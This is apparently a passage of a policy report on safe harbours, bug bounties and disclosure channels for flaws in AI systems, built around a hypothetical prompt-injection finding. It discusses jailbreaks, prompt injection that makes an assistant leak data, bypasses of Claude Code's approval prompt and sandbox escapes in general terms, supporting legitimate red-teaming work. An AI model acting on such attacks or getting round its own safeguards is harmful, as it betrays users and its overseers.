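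HackerOne based the AI statement on its *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement*, which it published in 2022 for ordinary software. The AI statement has a broader purpose but is narrower in several other ways.

| | Ordinary software (2022) | AI systems (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the research | Solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw | To test for, evaluate, investigate or correct a flaw, vulnerability or unintended outcome |
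| Who should mainly benefit | The whole class of devices or services, or their users | The AI system, or its users |
| Conflicting terms of service | The company waives them | The company grants an exemption "on a limited basis" |
| Condition | A good-faith effort to follow the programme's guidelines | The researcher reports the research to the company |
| Examples of bad faith | None | Withholding findings for payment, needless damage or data theft, copying the system to compete with it |
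| Suspension of accounts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The change in who should benefit could exclude some of the research that the AI text was meant to protect. A study of bias in a hiring tool mainly helps job applicants, but the tool's user is the employer. Southen's tests of Midjourney helped artists whether or not they had ever used it. A sympathetic company could reply that a fairer or more original system is safer, but including everyone the system affects would be simpler.

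The requirement to report is reasonable when a researcher has found a flaw, but read literally, it leaves her unprotected if she looked and found nothing. HackerOne warns in its guidance that tying protection to a step such as submitting a report creates uncertainty about the research that came before it. A cautious researcher would send Alder a short note even about tests that found no flaws.

Neither text mentions accounts, so the AI statement offers only the legal half of what Longpre and colleagues proposed. The omission is surprising, because three of those researchers complained about bans in the first sentence of a 2024 memo that HackerOne lists among the recommendations with which its text is "aligned". The exemption from terms of service helps a little, since Alder couldn't fairly close Dana's account for breaking a rule it had lifted. But many companies' terms let them close an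 account for any reason or none.

HackerOne advises in its guidance that a company should not be the only judge of good faith, and the guidance also includes a rule against removing protection retroactively. Neither point is in the statement that a company adopts, so a researcher might struggle to hold the company to them. HackerOne also says that adopting the statement does not change a programme's scope, so Alder could display the badge while leaving the assistant off its list of systems open to testing.

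It is hard to tell how many companies have adopted the AI statement. HackerOne (2022) named the travel site Kayak, the software company GitLab and Yahoo among the first adopters of the earlier statement, which is now the default for new programmes. Companies have to opt in to the AI statement, and only HackerOne's staff can then switch it off. HackerOne named no adopters in its 2026 announcement, which ended with a list of its prominent customers in general, including Anthropic and General Motors. Johnson did not name an adopter either, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had answered his request for comment when he published.

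There seems to be no independent study of whether safe harbour statements lead to more testing. In a 2022 survey by HackerOne, which sells the programmes that carry these statements, more than half of the hackers had found a vulnerability and not reported it. Twelve per cent blamed threatening legal language, while 20 per cent said the organisation had been difficult to deal with before. If those figures are right, a safe harbour removes a real obstacle but not the most common one.

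### Telling researchers from attackers

Facebook's 2018 objection that it couldn't tell good faith from bad also applies to AI companies, because anyone a company catches attacking its model can claim to have been testing it.

This is a weak objection to a legal safe harbour, because a company decides whether to sue after the event, when it can see what the person did with the results and whether he reported them. Someone who stole customers' data or kept the flaw to himself has broken the conditions and can't claim protection, whatever he says about his motives. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that US health-privacy law already makes this kind of distinction by letting medical researchers use very sensitive records under certain conditions.

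The objection is stronger against a promise about accounts, because the company may have to act while the requests are still coming in. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, relaying a *New York Times* report, describes several users whom Anthropic cut off in 2026. They had hidden their locations and what they were working on. One wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study how it spreads and evades the immune system. Such work can be legitimate science, and Anthropic could not establish whether these users meant harm.

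They were using Claude for biology, not testing it, so no safe harbour for AI research would have covered them. But someone who wanted to test whether Claude helps with dangerous biology would have to send very similar requests. Registration in advance is a good answer to this problem. An attacker could register a false project, but would have to give details the company could check, and disguising their location would count against them. For the most dangerous subjects, it also seems reasonable for a company to require approval before the test instead of offering an appeal after it.

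Companies also make the opposite mistake and block legitimate researchers. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), describes a security researcher, known online as log4j, whose account OpenAI closed on 23 October for "cyber abuse". He lost about $500 in credit. Two days earlier he had written publicly about reverse engineering his own Samsung television, and he said he had never used OpenAI's service to hunt for malicious vulnerabilities. An OpenAI researcher said such blocks were mostly accidents, because the boundary was hard to draw. OpenAI restored the account after 11 days and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it.

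The story comes mostly from log4j's own posts, and Kiến Thức noted that by 28 October OpenAI had not confirmed which activity led to the suspension. He also wasn't testing an AI system. Still, the case suggests why a technical safe harbour would be useful. He was well known and his complaint drew wide attention, which a less prominent researcher couldn't count on. Even 11 days is a long time for someone studying a hosted model, because the developer may change the model before the test can be repeated.

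### What a company cannot promise

A company cannot waive the criminal law. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the legal commitment they propose would protect researchers only from civil claims. They want governments to issue guidance on testing models for illegal output and, where appropriate, to create safe harbours of their own.

For most tests, the owner's written permission undermines a charge of unauthorised access. It doesn't help with offences that don't depend on permission. For example, some images are illegal to create regardless of who owns the image generator or what the owner has promised.

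A company also can't make promises for another company. GitHub's safe harbour for its bug bounty partly solves this for reports that also concern another company's product. GitHub may pass on details that don't identify the researcher, but only after telling her and getting the other company's commitment not to take legal action against her. It shares her name only with her written permission. Alder could use the same rule with the supplier of its model, which would protect Dana when Alder forwards her report, if the supplier agreed.

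### Promises that can be withdrawn

A company can delete a safe harbour after publishing it. The HackerOne text protects research conducted and reported "while this program is active". If Alder closed its programme after Dana had finished testing but before she sent her report, the wording would not protect her. She could cite HackerOne's advice against retroactive removal, and a court might hold Alder to a public promise she had relied on. She would be wise to keep a dated copy of the page.

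Even if research already done stays protected, a company can withdraw its promise as soon as the findings become embarrassing. Facebook offered journalists and researchers a tool called CrowdTangle, which showed how much attention posts received. After a run of unfavourable stories based on the tool's data, Facebook broke up the team behind it, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. An AI developer might likewise withdraw its safe harbour after a series of damaging jailbreaks.

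Some companies have declined to promise a safe harbour. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reports that several said they would not change their policies until the government made them. It therefore asks Congress to extend the proposed safe harbour for social media research to generative AI. Klyman and colleagues went further in a 2025 brief, saying that policymakers should require safe harbours if companies don't adopt them.

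Companies could not withdraw a safe harbour set by law, and a law could bind companies that will never volunteer one. A voluntary promise is still worth having while researchers wait for a law, because it can take effect the day the company publishes it and can cover researchers' accounts, which the draft social media bill did not.

### Whether vetted access is enough

Some developers prefer to choose their testers. Johnson describes OpenAI's network of outside red teamers, whom the company selects from applicants. OpenAI commissions the work and decides who does it. Some members may contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can apply separately to a programme on safety and misuse.

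Vetted access has clear advantages. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests writing a legal safe harbour into the agreement between a developer and its evaluators. The two sides would specify in advance which activities it protects and when the protection ends, which is far more certain than "on a limited basis". A developer can also show vetted evaluators things it would never show the public, such as a model's internal scores or a version that won't change during the study. Longpre and colleagues agree that rigorous research often needs such access.

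Independence is harder to secure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators keep full editorial control and refuse payments that depend on the result. These rules are sensible for evaluators a company has chosen, but they don't help those it has turned down. Midjourney, for example, would probably not invite Southen to look for plagiarism.

The number of testers also matters. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that thousands of people are willing to evaluate AI risks, many more than a company could hire or vet. Klyman and colleagues argue that the amount of academic work on jailbreaks doesn't show that researchers can do without protection, because much of it comes from groups with direct connections to the companies they assess. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that people outside the elite groups fear for their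 job prospects at those companies as well as for their accounts. A safe harbour can let these people keep working, though it can't make a company hire them.

Developers could reasonably offer both vetted access for studies that need to look inside a model and a public safe harbour for everything an ordinary user can try. Dana found her flaw as a paying customer, so vetted access would have protected her only if she had applied before she knew there was anything to find.

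## What AI vendors' disclosure policies accept, exclude and protect

A safe harbour protects only the research that the policy around it allows. If Alder promises not to sue anyone who follows its disclosure policy, but the policy excludes tests of the AI model, Dana may have no protection for the one test she has run. The scope of a policy matters as much as its legal wording. The broadest evidence on scope comes from Piao and colleagues' study of 264 vendors, but its data end in August 2025, and several of the largest developers have changed their programmes since.

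### How many vendors have a policy

Piao and colleagues chose vendors from the research firm Gartner's product lists in nine categories, including AI models, coding assistants and data-science platforms. Using these lists helped them exclude the many companies that advertise AI but barely use it. The sample includes OpenAI, Google, Meta, Apple and DeepSeek. It is less informative about small firms that build products on another company's model, and a preliminary look suggested that these firms had not yet begun to address AI in their policies.

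For each vendor, the researchers searched the main bounty platforms, the web and collections of *security.txt* files, in which websites state where to report a vulnerability. They found 168 documents and split each into up to 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. The policies of 48 vendors mentioned AI flaws. Two researchers independently coded a sample of 100 passages from these policies and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). One of them then coded the rest.

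The researchers found no reporting channel for 96 vendors, or 36 per cent. Another 21 gave only a contact address or a few lines of text, about 16 per cent had a disclosure policy without payment, and 40 per cent ran a bug bounty. Companies that make AI models had the lowest share without a channel, at 8 per cent, compared with 68 per cent of data-science platforms. They suggest that outsiders may find those platforms harder to reach and attack than a public chatbot.

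Only 18 per cent of the 264 vendors mentioned AI issues in their policies. Of these 48 policies, about 32 (67 per cent) had a safe-harbour clause, compared with about 22 (18 per cent) of the 120 policies that did not mention AI issues. Overall, about one in five vendors had such a clause.

Mentioning AI probably did not lead vendors to add a safe harbour. Vendors that mentioned AI had fuller policies in general, and 65 per cent of them made commitments about response times, compared with 31 per cent of the others. Large companies with experienced security teams are likely both to mention AI and to offer a safe harbour. The researchers also identified safe harbours by their headings, so they may have missed promises in the middle of other paragraphs. They counted a clause that leaves everything to the vendor's discretion the same as one that gives up specific legal claims.

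Only 9 per cent of the policies that did not mention AI named a particular law, such as the CFAA or the DMCA. Many instead told researchers to obey all applicable laws, which is little help to someone testing an AI system because lawyers disagree about what those laws forbid.

### Which flaws are in scope

The paper's text gives slightly different percentages for the same flaw in different places, so the counts below for the main vulnerability types come from its table.

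| Type of flaw | Mentions as in scope | Mentions as out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small and count only policies that mention the flaw. Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of 14 mentions, but nearly all of the 264 vendors did not mention it.

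Vendors were most willing to accept flaws that they described by result. Across six categories defined by what goes wrong, such as access to data or damage to the system's integrity, 29 of 32 mentions were in scope. Vendors more often excluded flaws that they described by technique, such as jailbreaks, or by the content of an answer. The same flaw can fit both kinds of description. Dana could report hers as prompt injection or as a way for a stranger to read a customer's email. Based on these figures, she would do better to describe the email access first.

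The even split on harmful output is harder to interpret because the category seems to combine offensive or dangerous text with output that is unsafe for other software to process. A security team would have good reason to treat the two differently.

Eight vendors said they excluded AI flaws for lack of demonstrable impact. The project-management company Asana, for example, ruled out bugs with "no measurable security impact". Seven said the supposed attack was expected behaviour, and four accepted the flaw as a low risk. Others cited poor reproducibility or the difficulty of fixing a model. Asking for evidence of impact is reasonable, but requiring *security* impact automatically excludes a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. Expected behaviour is also a weak reason when only the vendor expects it, because a customer who relies on a model's answer may not know that the model invents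 facts.

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* adds a practical reason for excluding jailbreaks. Google pays only the first person to report a bug, and it had difficulty deciding when two jailbreaks are the same. There may also be an unlimited number of them. This is a good argument against paying for each new wording that gets past a safeguard, but it does not justify refusing the reports, because a developer can learn from a hundred similar jailbreaks without paying for any of them.

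Piao and colleagues found 33 bug bounty programmes with public information on rewards for AI flaws. Twenty used the same reward scale as for other vulnerabilities, nine paid more for AI flaws of comparable severity, and four paid less. None of the nine paid more for an AI flaw than its maximum reward for other vulnerabilities.

### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. One of these, "proactive", covers 46 vendors whose policies address AI flaws and offer some way to report them. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, are "active supporters" that encourage reports of AI flaws, usually with definitions or examples. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and NVIDIA, add AI products or types of flaw to an existing list with little explanation. The remaining eight, which included OpenAI at the time of the study,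 keep AI flaws out of their main programme and offer an unpaid channel for them.

The 115 silent vendors accept vulnerability reports but have written nothing about AI. Of these, 49 use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, whose submission forms list AI flaws as categories. A researcher can therefore choose "prompt injection" from a menu without knowing whether the vendor accepts reports of it.

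The other 103 are called restrictive, which is misleading for most of them because only seven refuse AI reports. Among those seven, Tripadvisor declares attacks on its AI systems ineligible, and the bank Nubank excludes them "temporarily". The other 96 are the companies with no channel for any kind of report, and many may be young firms that have not thought about disclosure. The profiles also don't quite match the rest of the data, because the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse make 53, but only 48 vendors have policies that mention AI.

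A vendor's policy may not match what it does. The coding tool Cursor was among the silent vendors, yet it had fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection run any code on a user's machine. A vendor that invites AI reports may also reject most of them. Ten vendors ran private bounties whose scope only invited researchers could see. The study can therefore show what a researcher knows before she starts testing, which affects whether she takes the risk, but not how vendors treat her report.

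### Policies compared with incidents and research

To compare the policies with actual harms, Piao and colleagues took 1,130 entries from the AI Incident Database, up to December 2024, and kept about 320 that involved vendors in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26 per cent of these, and misinformation 15 per cent. According to the paper's summary, most incidents concerned content safety, but these two groups total 41 per cent, and a different grouping elsewhere in the paper gives 47 per cent. Content safety was therefore the largest problem, though perhaps not the majority of incidents. Only 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports of content safety issues under their disclosure policies.

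The academic literature had the same emphasis as the policies. More than half of the papers compared dealt with adversarial inputs, data poisoning or model extraction. This is unsurprising, because all the papers compared came from four security conferences. A sample from fairness or human-computer interaction conferences would probably have covered quite different topics.

Vendors' policies also tended to lag behind research. Academics published the first model-extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor in the study explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for prompt injection, which Asana's policy mentioned in 2020. These dates mark when vendors made their positions clear, and some may have accepted AI reports under general rules earlier.

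Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors track biased or false output through a separate channel and share enough data for outsiders to study the harm. They don't argue that vendors should pay for reports of these problems. Their recommendation seems a sensible minimum. A bounty pays for a particular discovery, but bias usually appears as a pattern across many answers, and there may be no one person who found it first.

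### The largest developers' programmes

OpenAI has changed its approach most since the study. Its security bounty excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations because, OpenAI says, model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It directs reports of these issues to a feedback form. In March 2026, it added a public safety bounty for some flaws that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The teams running the two bounties can pass reports to each other, so a researcher who picks the wrong one need not start again.

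| Programme | Date | What it covers | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security bounty | Undated rules | Security vulnerabilities; excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations | $591 on average in early 2026 |
| OpenAI, safety bounty | March 2026 | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's own information, ways round account controls; excludes jailbreaks | Up to $7,500 |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks that pass a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 |
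| Anthropic, security bounty | May 2026 | Flaws in infrastructure and code; excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations | $100 for some minor reports; others vary |
| Google, AI bounty | October 2025 | Attacks that alter a victim's account or data, or steal data; excludes jailbreaks | Up to $30,000 |
| Microsoft, Copilot bounty | Updated February 2025 | Vulnerabilities in Copilot | Up to $30,000 |

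OpenAI's safety bounty covers prompt injection by a third party, the type of flaw in Dana's case, but only if the attack works at least 50 per cent of the time. An attack that took over Alder's assistant in 5 per cent of attempts would not qualify, though an attacker with enough targets could still use it.

The threshold makes triage much easier, because an attack that works half the time will nearly always succeed at least once in ten attempts. However, the announcement does not specify the number of attempts. If a triager makes ten attempts and requires five successes, an attack with a true success rate of 60 per cent will fail the check about one time in six, and one with a rate of 40 per cent will pass more than a third of the time. The threshold is also less useful as a measure of danger. A fairer rule would weigh the success rate against the harm and the number of people an attacker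 could target.

OpenAI will also pay for outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning. Much the same technique may get a model to produce forbidden content, but that is generally ineligible. This distinction is consistent with the counts for model extraction and jailbreaks. Reports of ways to evade an account ban are also eligible, although a researcher would want to know before testing one that she won't lose her account.

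SecurityWeek reported that the safety bounty pays up to $7,500 and uses the security bounty's rules, with some additions. DIGIT reported that a few days after its launch, the safety bounty had paid for two reports, at an average of $500. By then, the security bounty had rewarded 417 bugs and was paying an average of $591. These sums would not support a specialist for long, particularly one who must run hundreds of attempts to measure how often a flaw appears.

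OpenAI pays far more for a small class of jailbreaks. In July 2026, it doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). A universal jailbreak is a single technique that gets past a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. Testers must beat a challenge OpenAI sets in advance, which largely removes Google's difficulty in telling one jailbreak from another. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is easy to justify when the finding could help someone make a weapon, but it also means the public depends on OpenAI to learn how often testers succeed.

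Anthropic makes a similar division. Under its May 2026 rules, it pays for flaws in its infrastructure and code and asks researchers to email jailbreaks to a separate address. Its disclosure policy, last updated in February 2025, gives a different address for jailbreaks. Anthropic also has a form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats and runs bounties on its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. A researcher with a serious jailbreak thus has four possible places to send it, and only some of them lead to payment. According to DIGIT, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak in 2025.

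In its first criteria for AI rewards, Google (2023) excluded harmful uses of an AI product that were already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer that was already available online. It also sent complaints about copyrighted output to another channel, so a finding like Southen's about copied images would not have earned a reward. OpenAI's safety bounty now similarly excludes information that is easy to find with a search engine. Both rules base eligibility on what the AI system adds to what an attacker could already do, which is a better test than whether the answer looks alarming.

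For some years, Google handled many AI reports under a programme for abuse risks. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that someone can use in an unexpected way to cause damage. The remedy is often to limit large-scale misuse while keeping the feature. This approach suits AI systems better than requiring a patch for every valid report, because a developer can reward the report of a flaw that it can only partly fix.

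In October 2025 Google moved AI flaws into a separate reward programme. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes Google's managers admitting that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear". SecurityWeek reported a top reward of $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and $15,000 for stealing sensitive data. TechRadar puts the maximum for a single report at $30,000, presumably with a bonus. One panel now considers each report under both the security and abuse rules and pays the higher amount.

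SecurityWeek lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems among the exclusions. Excluding prompt injection seems at odds with the top reward, since it is an obvious way to make an assistant change someone's data. The two rules are compatible if Google pays for reports of the damage an attack can do to a victim, but not for reports of prompt injection alone. Dana could then expect a reward for showing that a stranger's document makes the assistant leak a customer's email, but not for showing only that the assistant follows the document's instructions.

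According to TechRadar, Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI flaws in about two years. ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* reports that Google paid $11.8 million for all bugs in one year. If the AI payments were spread evenly, they made up roughly 2 per cent of that year's total. The low share may reflect narrow scope, low rewards or the much larger number of ordinary products.

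Microsoft says its Copilot bounty pays up to $30,000. In *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* (2025), it also promised workshops and other training for aspiring AI researchers. Piao and colleagues found that Microsoft had revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor in their study, mostly to refine how it assesses reports and sets payments. Microsoft also publishes a separate severity table for AI flaws, so researchers can estimate a finding's rating before they submit it. According to ITPro, Microsoft has since extended its bounties to all its products and to some code by other companies, which helps when the flaw is in a component that Microsoft uses but did not write.

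In August 2025, Meta was also among the vendors that actively encouraged AI reports. It published its reasons for reducing a reward, such as the attacker gaining only "limited internal access". A list of deductions lets a researcher dispute a low payment by citing the vendor's own criteria.

### What the legal wording protects

OpenAI's bounty rules exclude model issues from payment but extend its safe harbour to research on them, provided the researcher follows the policy. This protection is valuable because people who test for jailbreaks are the most likely to break a model's usage rules. It is easy to miss, since OpenAI makes no legal commitment on its general disclosure page and refers readers to the bounty.

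Anthropic's policies are less clear about jailbreak research. The company promises not to pursue legal action against anyone who, in its "sole determination", makes a good-faith effort to research and disclose vulnerabilities under its policy. It welcomes emails about jailbreaks, but its bounty rules put them out of scope and its disclosure policy excludes adversarial testing of its models. A researcher could argue that an invitation to report jailbreaks implies permission to look for them, but she should not have to rely on that argument. Anthropic could add a sentence saying whether its promise covers this research.

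For comparison, IBM (2025) has an unusually detailed safe harbour for security research in general.

| | OpenAI, bounty rules (undated) | Anthropic, bounty policy (May 2026) | IBM, safe harbour (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declares the research authorised | Yes, if it complies with the policy | No, but promises not to take legal action | Yes, if it complies with the policy |
| Jailbreak research | Protected, though normally unpaid | Unclear | Not mentioned |
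| Conflicting terms of service | The bounty policy takes precedence | Not mentioned | Waived |
| When the researcher may publish | When OpenAI allows it, with a target of 90 days | When Anthropic confirms in writing | After a reasonable time set by IBM, preferably at least 30 days after a fix |

Anthropic's promise binds only Anthropic. The authorisation that OpenAI and IBM give could also help researchers if someone else sues or prosecutes them. IBM will make its authorisation known if a third party sues over research that followed the policy.

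In return, IBM requires researchers to report a flaw as soon as possible and to use an exploit only to confirm that the flaw exists. They may not take data, keep a lasting way into the system or move from there to other systems. IBM also prohibits phishing, physical break-ins and overloading its network. It copies the standard definition of good faith, under which research must be designed to avoid harming individuals or the public, but adds IBM itself. IBM does not define harm, so the addition could be read to include embarrassment to the company, though a court would probably expect something more concrete.

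IBM requires researchers to stop testing once they have established that a vulnerability exists, a condition that fits AI systems badly. It is sensible for a bug that works every time, because a second demonstration adds nothing. But if a flaw appears in 5 per cent of attempts, a single success gives almost no idea how common it is, and the researcher would have to stop before finding out. Anthropic's limit on exploiting a flaw beyond what is "minimally required" to prove it has a similar effect, while OpenAI's 50 per cent rule requires the repetition that such limits discourage. A policy written for AI could allow repeated tests, up to a stated number, on the researcher's own accounts and data.

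Anthropic also expects researchers to comply with all applicable laws "at all times". Read strictly, this weakens the promise where it matters most, because a researcher whose test arguably broke the CFAA would also have broken a condition of her protection. The Copyright Office removed a comparable condition from the security-research exemption in 2021. Vulnerabilities disclosed before a policy update stay under the policy in force when they were disclosed, which gives researchers some protection against later changes. Like HackerOne's text, this wording does not cover tests finished but not yet reported when the policy changes.

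The secrecy terms are hardest to apply to flaws that nobody can fully fix. IBM's recommended 30 days of secrecy begin when a fix becomes available, so they never begin if there is no fix. OpenAI aims to let bounty researchers publish within 90 days of a report, but its CVE policy of November 2025 gives no such target. Anthropic's terms require a researcher to wait for written confirmation and set no date after which she may assume it.

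### Disputes over intended behaviour

Many disagreements about scope are about whether the system did what the vendor intended, as when vendors dismissed some of the *Takedown* reports on coding agents. Vendors now try to settle such cases in advance in their rules. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which it edits files without asking the user each time, and other software on the same machine may then run those files. In its May 2026 rules, Anthropic holds the user who switched the mode on responsible for this and does not count it as a vulnerability. OpenAI likewise excludes code that ChatGPT runs inside its sandbox, an isolated environment built for that purpose, and tells researchers how to check whether they have actually escaped it.

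OpenAI's exclusion is easy to accept, because running code in the sandbox is a feature and escaping the sandbox would still count as a vulnerability. Anthropic's is more debatable, because a user who lets an agent edit a project automatically may not realise that she is also letting it run code. She did choose that setting, though, and a company can't be responsible for every program on a customer's computer. The exclusion is fair only if the warning she sees when choosing the setting makes clear that it can let the agent run code. Anthropic has a useful compromise for such cases, a discretionary $100 award for reports that lead it to document a risk.

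A vendor can also accept that a behaviour is a flaw and still turn away most reports of it. Anthropic is preparing a general fix for bypasses of the Claude Code prompt that asks users to approve a command. It still welcomes reports of these bypasses, but warns that it will probably close as duplicates any that the fix will cover. One thorough fix is better for users than a series of small ones, but for the researcher the result is the same as a rejection, and she can't check whether her finding had the same cause as the others.

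The vendor decides in all these cases. Anthropic determines "at our sole discretion" whether a vulnerability exists, and OpenAI reserves the right to lower a report's priority, though it promises the researcher a detailed explanation. Neither offers an independent review. The researcher's main remaining way to contest the decision is to publish, but the secrecy terms leave her unsure whether she may. Anthropic's secrecy terms apply to a "discovered vulnerability", so if Anthropic has told her that her finding is not a vulnerability, she has a good argument that they don't cover it. A vendor could remove this uncertainty by confirming in its rejection message that she is free to publish.

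## Reporting a flaw that affects several developers, and deciding when to publish

CERT/CC's *CVD Guide* reduces coordinated disclosure to two questions that the finder of a flaw keeps asking until there is nothing left to do: what should I do with this information, and who else should I tell? For the file-storage bug, the vendor was the only party to tell. Dana has to consider Alder, whose assistant she tested, and Birch and Cedar, whose assistants probably share the flaw because developers build and train their models in similar ways. If Alder rents its model, she should also tell the model's developer. Each company has its own reporting form and its own view of when she may speak publicly.

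### Twelve places to send a report

For their 2026 paper on FLARE-AI, a system for reporting AI flaws, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing schemes. Four come from developers (one from Anthropic, one from Google and two from OpenAI). The other eight come from security bodies, a bounty platform and collections of AI incidents. The comparison predates OpenAI's safety bounty of March 2026.

Three of the 12 allow anonymous reports, nine have some route to publication, and eight have a process for coordinating with other organisations. The forms range from 7 fields for OpenAI's security bounty to 53 for MITRE's ATLAS, a project on attacks against AI systems. Longer forms do not always cover more kinds of information. MITRE's 53 fields cover 19 kinds, while the 29 fields in a scheme from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) cover 21.

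The researchers reached the figure of eight, which includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI's bounty, by recording whether a process for sharing reports exists. But the same paper finds little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors. A developer can have a process for telling a supplier or a government about a flaw without ever telling a rival that a jailbreak works on both their models, and competition gives it a reason to keep quiet.

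Even specialists struggle to find the right place to report a flaw. Many AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, and fewer still knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. Some developers have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. The finder must then work out what each recipient accepts and describe the same flaw again under a different set of categories. If a flaw affects three developers, the finder may reasonably give up after reporting it to the first.

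Triagers have the opposite complaint, that the forms leave out information they need. Recipients told the researchers that they prioritise reports partly by whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms include a question about this. A triager relying on any of the other forms could unknowingly schedule a repair for after the details are published.

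The survey also found that few schemes give guidance on reports containing material that is illegal to possess.

### What each recipient does with a report

Most of the organisations other than the developers do not try to get a flaw fixed. The table follows the descriptions by Longpre and colleagues.

| Recipient | What it collects | What it does with a report |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any vendor's product | Contacts affected vendors and may publish an advisory |
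| CISA | Security incidents, especially in government and critical infrastructure | Coordinates the response and analyses the threat |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacks on AI systems from any vendor | Studies attack methods and defences, and shares reports |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bounty platform | AI flaws from any vendor | Coordinates between the finder and the vendor |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents that have appeared in the news | Publishes and classifies them |
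| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | AI failures, vulnerabilities and harms | Publishes them under security, ethics or performance |
| AIAAIC, a repository run by independent researchers | AI incidents and controversies | Publishes them |
| OECD | Incidents, in a common format for governments | Has no public form yet; the Netherlands uses the format internally |

CERT/CC is the most useful of these for Dana. The circumstances it lists as counting in favour of taking a case include a flaw that affects several vendors, a vendor that has been silent for about two weeks, and a finder who wants to stay anonymous. Its staff would contact Birch and Cedar for her. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the vendor and the finder usually see a draft of the advisory (a "vulnerability note") one to two weeks before it is published.

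In exchange, the finder gives up control of the timetable. CERT/CC considers her comments but makes the final decisions about coordination and what it publishes, and it may publish nothing.

CERT/CC also handles some flaws that developers exclude from their security programmes. In January 2025 it published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*, which describes a jailbreak of one OpenAI model. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* followed in April and covers techniques that worked against services from several developers. OpenAI does not assign CVE identifiers to jailbreaks, so a customer who checked only OpenAI's CVE entries could miss a flaw that CERT/CC had publicly warned about.

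The incident databases are useful for counting harms and spotting patterns, but reporting a flaw to one can amount to publishing it, and the AI Incident Database draws on events the press has already covered. Definitions of an incident also differ. Longpre and colleagues use the word for an event that has caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also include events that could have caused harm but did not. A count of "AI incidents" may therefore change just because the definition does.

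### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI is an open-source website that accepts reports of every kind of flaw and aims to save finders from filling in separate forms. Its form opens with three yes-or-no questions. The first screens out reports involving child sexual abuse material and directs the finder to the proper authorities. The other two are whether harm has already occurred and whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. The answers determine whether a report is classed as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, which is a condition that might lead to an incident.

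The sorting determines which questions follow. For example, someone reporting a chatbot that invents medical facts does not have to describe an attacker's resources. Only six fields are compulsory, but a finder can fill in up to 30. When she selects a product, FLARE-AI shows the developer's usage policies so that she can identify which rule the behaviour may break. The designers changed this part's label from "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" after a complaint that the early wording made finders seem to admit wrongdoing. That worry is reasonable, since finders may have broken a vendor's terms to find the flaw.

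The result is a file that software can read. One version uses JSON, a common text format that labels each piece of information. The other, JSON-LD, also links the labels to shared definitions, so that two organisations' programs can match reports about the same model. FLARE-AI can convert a report into the format that CERT/CC uses, and it collects the details needed to request a CVE identifier.

The finder can download the file without sending it to anyone. If she wants to send it, she can choose from dozens of developers, agencies, coordinators and databases, and FLARE-AI delivers it through their programming interfaces or official email addresses. FLARE-AI also suggests recipients based on the file's contents, such as the developer of a model it names. Several organisations have committed to receiving reports this way, but this does not oblige them to fix a flaw or refrain from suing the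 finder.

Routing a report correctly depends on accurate answers. Longpre and colleagues print a sample report that recasts the extraction attack by Carlini and colleagues as a submission. It lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system but describes recovering layers from ada and babbage. It also records that real-world harm has occurred, although the attack was a research demonstration. The report would still reach OpenAI, which made all three models, but a triager who trusted the fields would start with the wrong model and look for harm that hadn't occurred.

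Storage is another weak point, because a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI keeps no copy of a report by default. But the paper also describes interfaces that let recipients search for reports and export them in bulk, which implies that somebody stores the reports finders choose to send. Anyone with a serious unfixed flaw to report would want to know who stores these reports and for how long.

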